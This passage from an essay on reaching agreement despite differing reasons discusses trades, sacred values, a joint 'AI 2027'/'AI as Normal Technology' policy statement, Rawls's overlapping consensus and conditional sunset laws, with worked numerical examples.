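Opponents would block the first proposal on its own, and supporters would block the second. Together the two proposals leave each side 5 points better off, because each concedes what it cares about less. Nobody has to revise *w*, the weight of a gun owner's self-defence, or admit they were wrong. The scores needn't be comparable between the two sides, since each side compares only its own scores.

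The trade depends on the sides having different priorities. If opponents scored background checks at −8 and the permits at +3, the package would leave them 5 points worse off, and they would refuse it. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate how much it is giving up.

People who treat something as an absolute limit may refuse even to discuss a price. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found that adding money to a proposed peace deal made people angrier if they regarded the land or other issue at stake as sacred. A symbolic concession from the other side made them less angry. The opponent of capital punishment who draws the line at intentional killing would probably also be angered by an offer of lower taxes in exchange for a few executions.

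### Common ground on AI

The dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* produced an agreement of Sunstein's kind. In late 2025, people from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people in all areas, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed mostly about whether it would arrive soon.

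They also agreed on a good deal of policy. They thought that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency from AI companies, outside audits and incident reporting, and wanted governments to be able to track what the industry was doing. Both groups thought that it would be bad for a company to let AI improve itself rapidly in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

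They supported these measures for different reasons. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research within a few years wants audits because there may be little other warning. Someone who thinks this unlikely can want audits for much the same reasons they want aircraft or medicines inspected, and because the results would help show who is right. The statement is strongest on measures that cost little and produce information. Restrictions on who may have powerful models are harder to agree on, because Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that these would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

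A sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study wanted the same policies whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The sceptic was right about measures that do little harm. Sixty per cent of humanity is about five billion people, so a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save 5 million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and 125 million if it is 25%. If the measure also delayed new medicines and a million people died as a result, people who hold either estimate should still support it.

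If the delay led to 20 million deaths, the person at 25% should still support the measure and the person at 1% should oppose it. They can cooperate on any measure that would lead to fewer than 5 million deaths. That may include most of what governments are considering at any one time, but it might not include a long halt to AI development.

### When circumstances change

The main objection to agreements like these is that they are fragile. If two people support a rule for different reasons, a new fact can remove one person's reason but not the other's.

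The economists and philosophers who accepted the same discount rate are an example. Suppose one person sets δ, the discount for time alone, at 0 and η, the discount for future people being richer, at 1. Another sets them at 1% and 0.5. If both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year, both get a rate of 2%, and they agree that preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $140 today. If growth falls to 0.5%, the first person's rate drops to 0.5% and the second's to 1.25%. Preventing the same damage is then worth about $610 to the first and $290 to the second, so their disagreement about δ and η, which they never had to discuss before, now matters.

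The AI agreement could break in the same way. If AI began to speed up its own development dramatically, one group might call for emergency restrictions while the other asked for more evidence. If ten years passed without such a speedup, the second group might see less need for special rules.

Rawls had a reply to one version of this objection. He distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only because it can't win. Where Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other, they had a truce of this kind, and either side would have ended it if it had become strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus support the rules for moral reasons of their own, so they should go on supporting them after gaining power. Rawls also hoped that a truce could grow into a consensus as people got used to living under it. But a consensus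 protects an agreement only from changes in power, and doesn't help when the facts behind somebody's reasons turn out differently.

An agreement can also be sturdier when the parties have different reasons for it. Suppose three groups support a law, and each group's reason has a 20% chance of collapsing within ten years. If all three share one reason, the chance that they all abandon the law is 20%. If they have three independent reasons and the law needs the support of any two groups, the chance that it loses its majority is only about 10%. If it needs all three, as a treaty might, the chance that at least one drops out is 49%. So the objection is strongest against agreements that give every party a veto, and much weaker against ordinary laws.

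People can also plan for the change in advance. A and B disagree about whether a regulation will work, and this difference can itself be the basis of a deal. Suppose the regulation will bring a net benefit of $20 million a year if it works and a net loss of $10 million a year if it doesn't. A gives it a 10% chance and B gives it 60%. They can make it permanent, or they can pass it on the condition that it lapses after two years unless hospital records that both trust show that injuries have fallen. Over ten years, each expects the following:

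| | Permanent law | Law that lapses after two years if it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$70 million | +$2 million |
| B | +$80 million | +$112 million |

A opposes the permanent law but can just about accept the conditional one, because A expects it to lapse quickly and the loss to be small. B also prefers the conditional law, since it limits the damage if B is wrong. Neither has moved towards the other's estimate. The deal works only if the records can show the answer within two years, so it wouldn't help people who disagree about whether disarming a population leads, over several generations, to tyranny.
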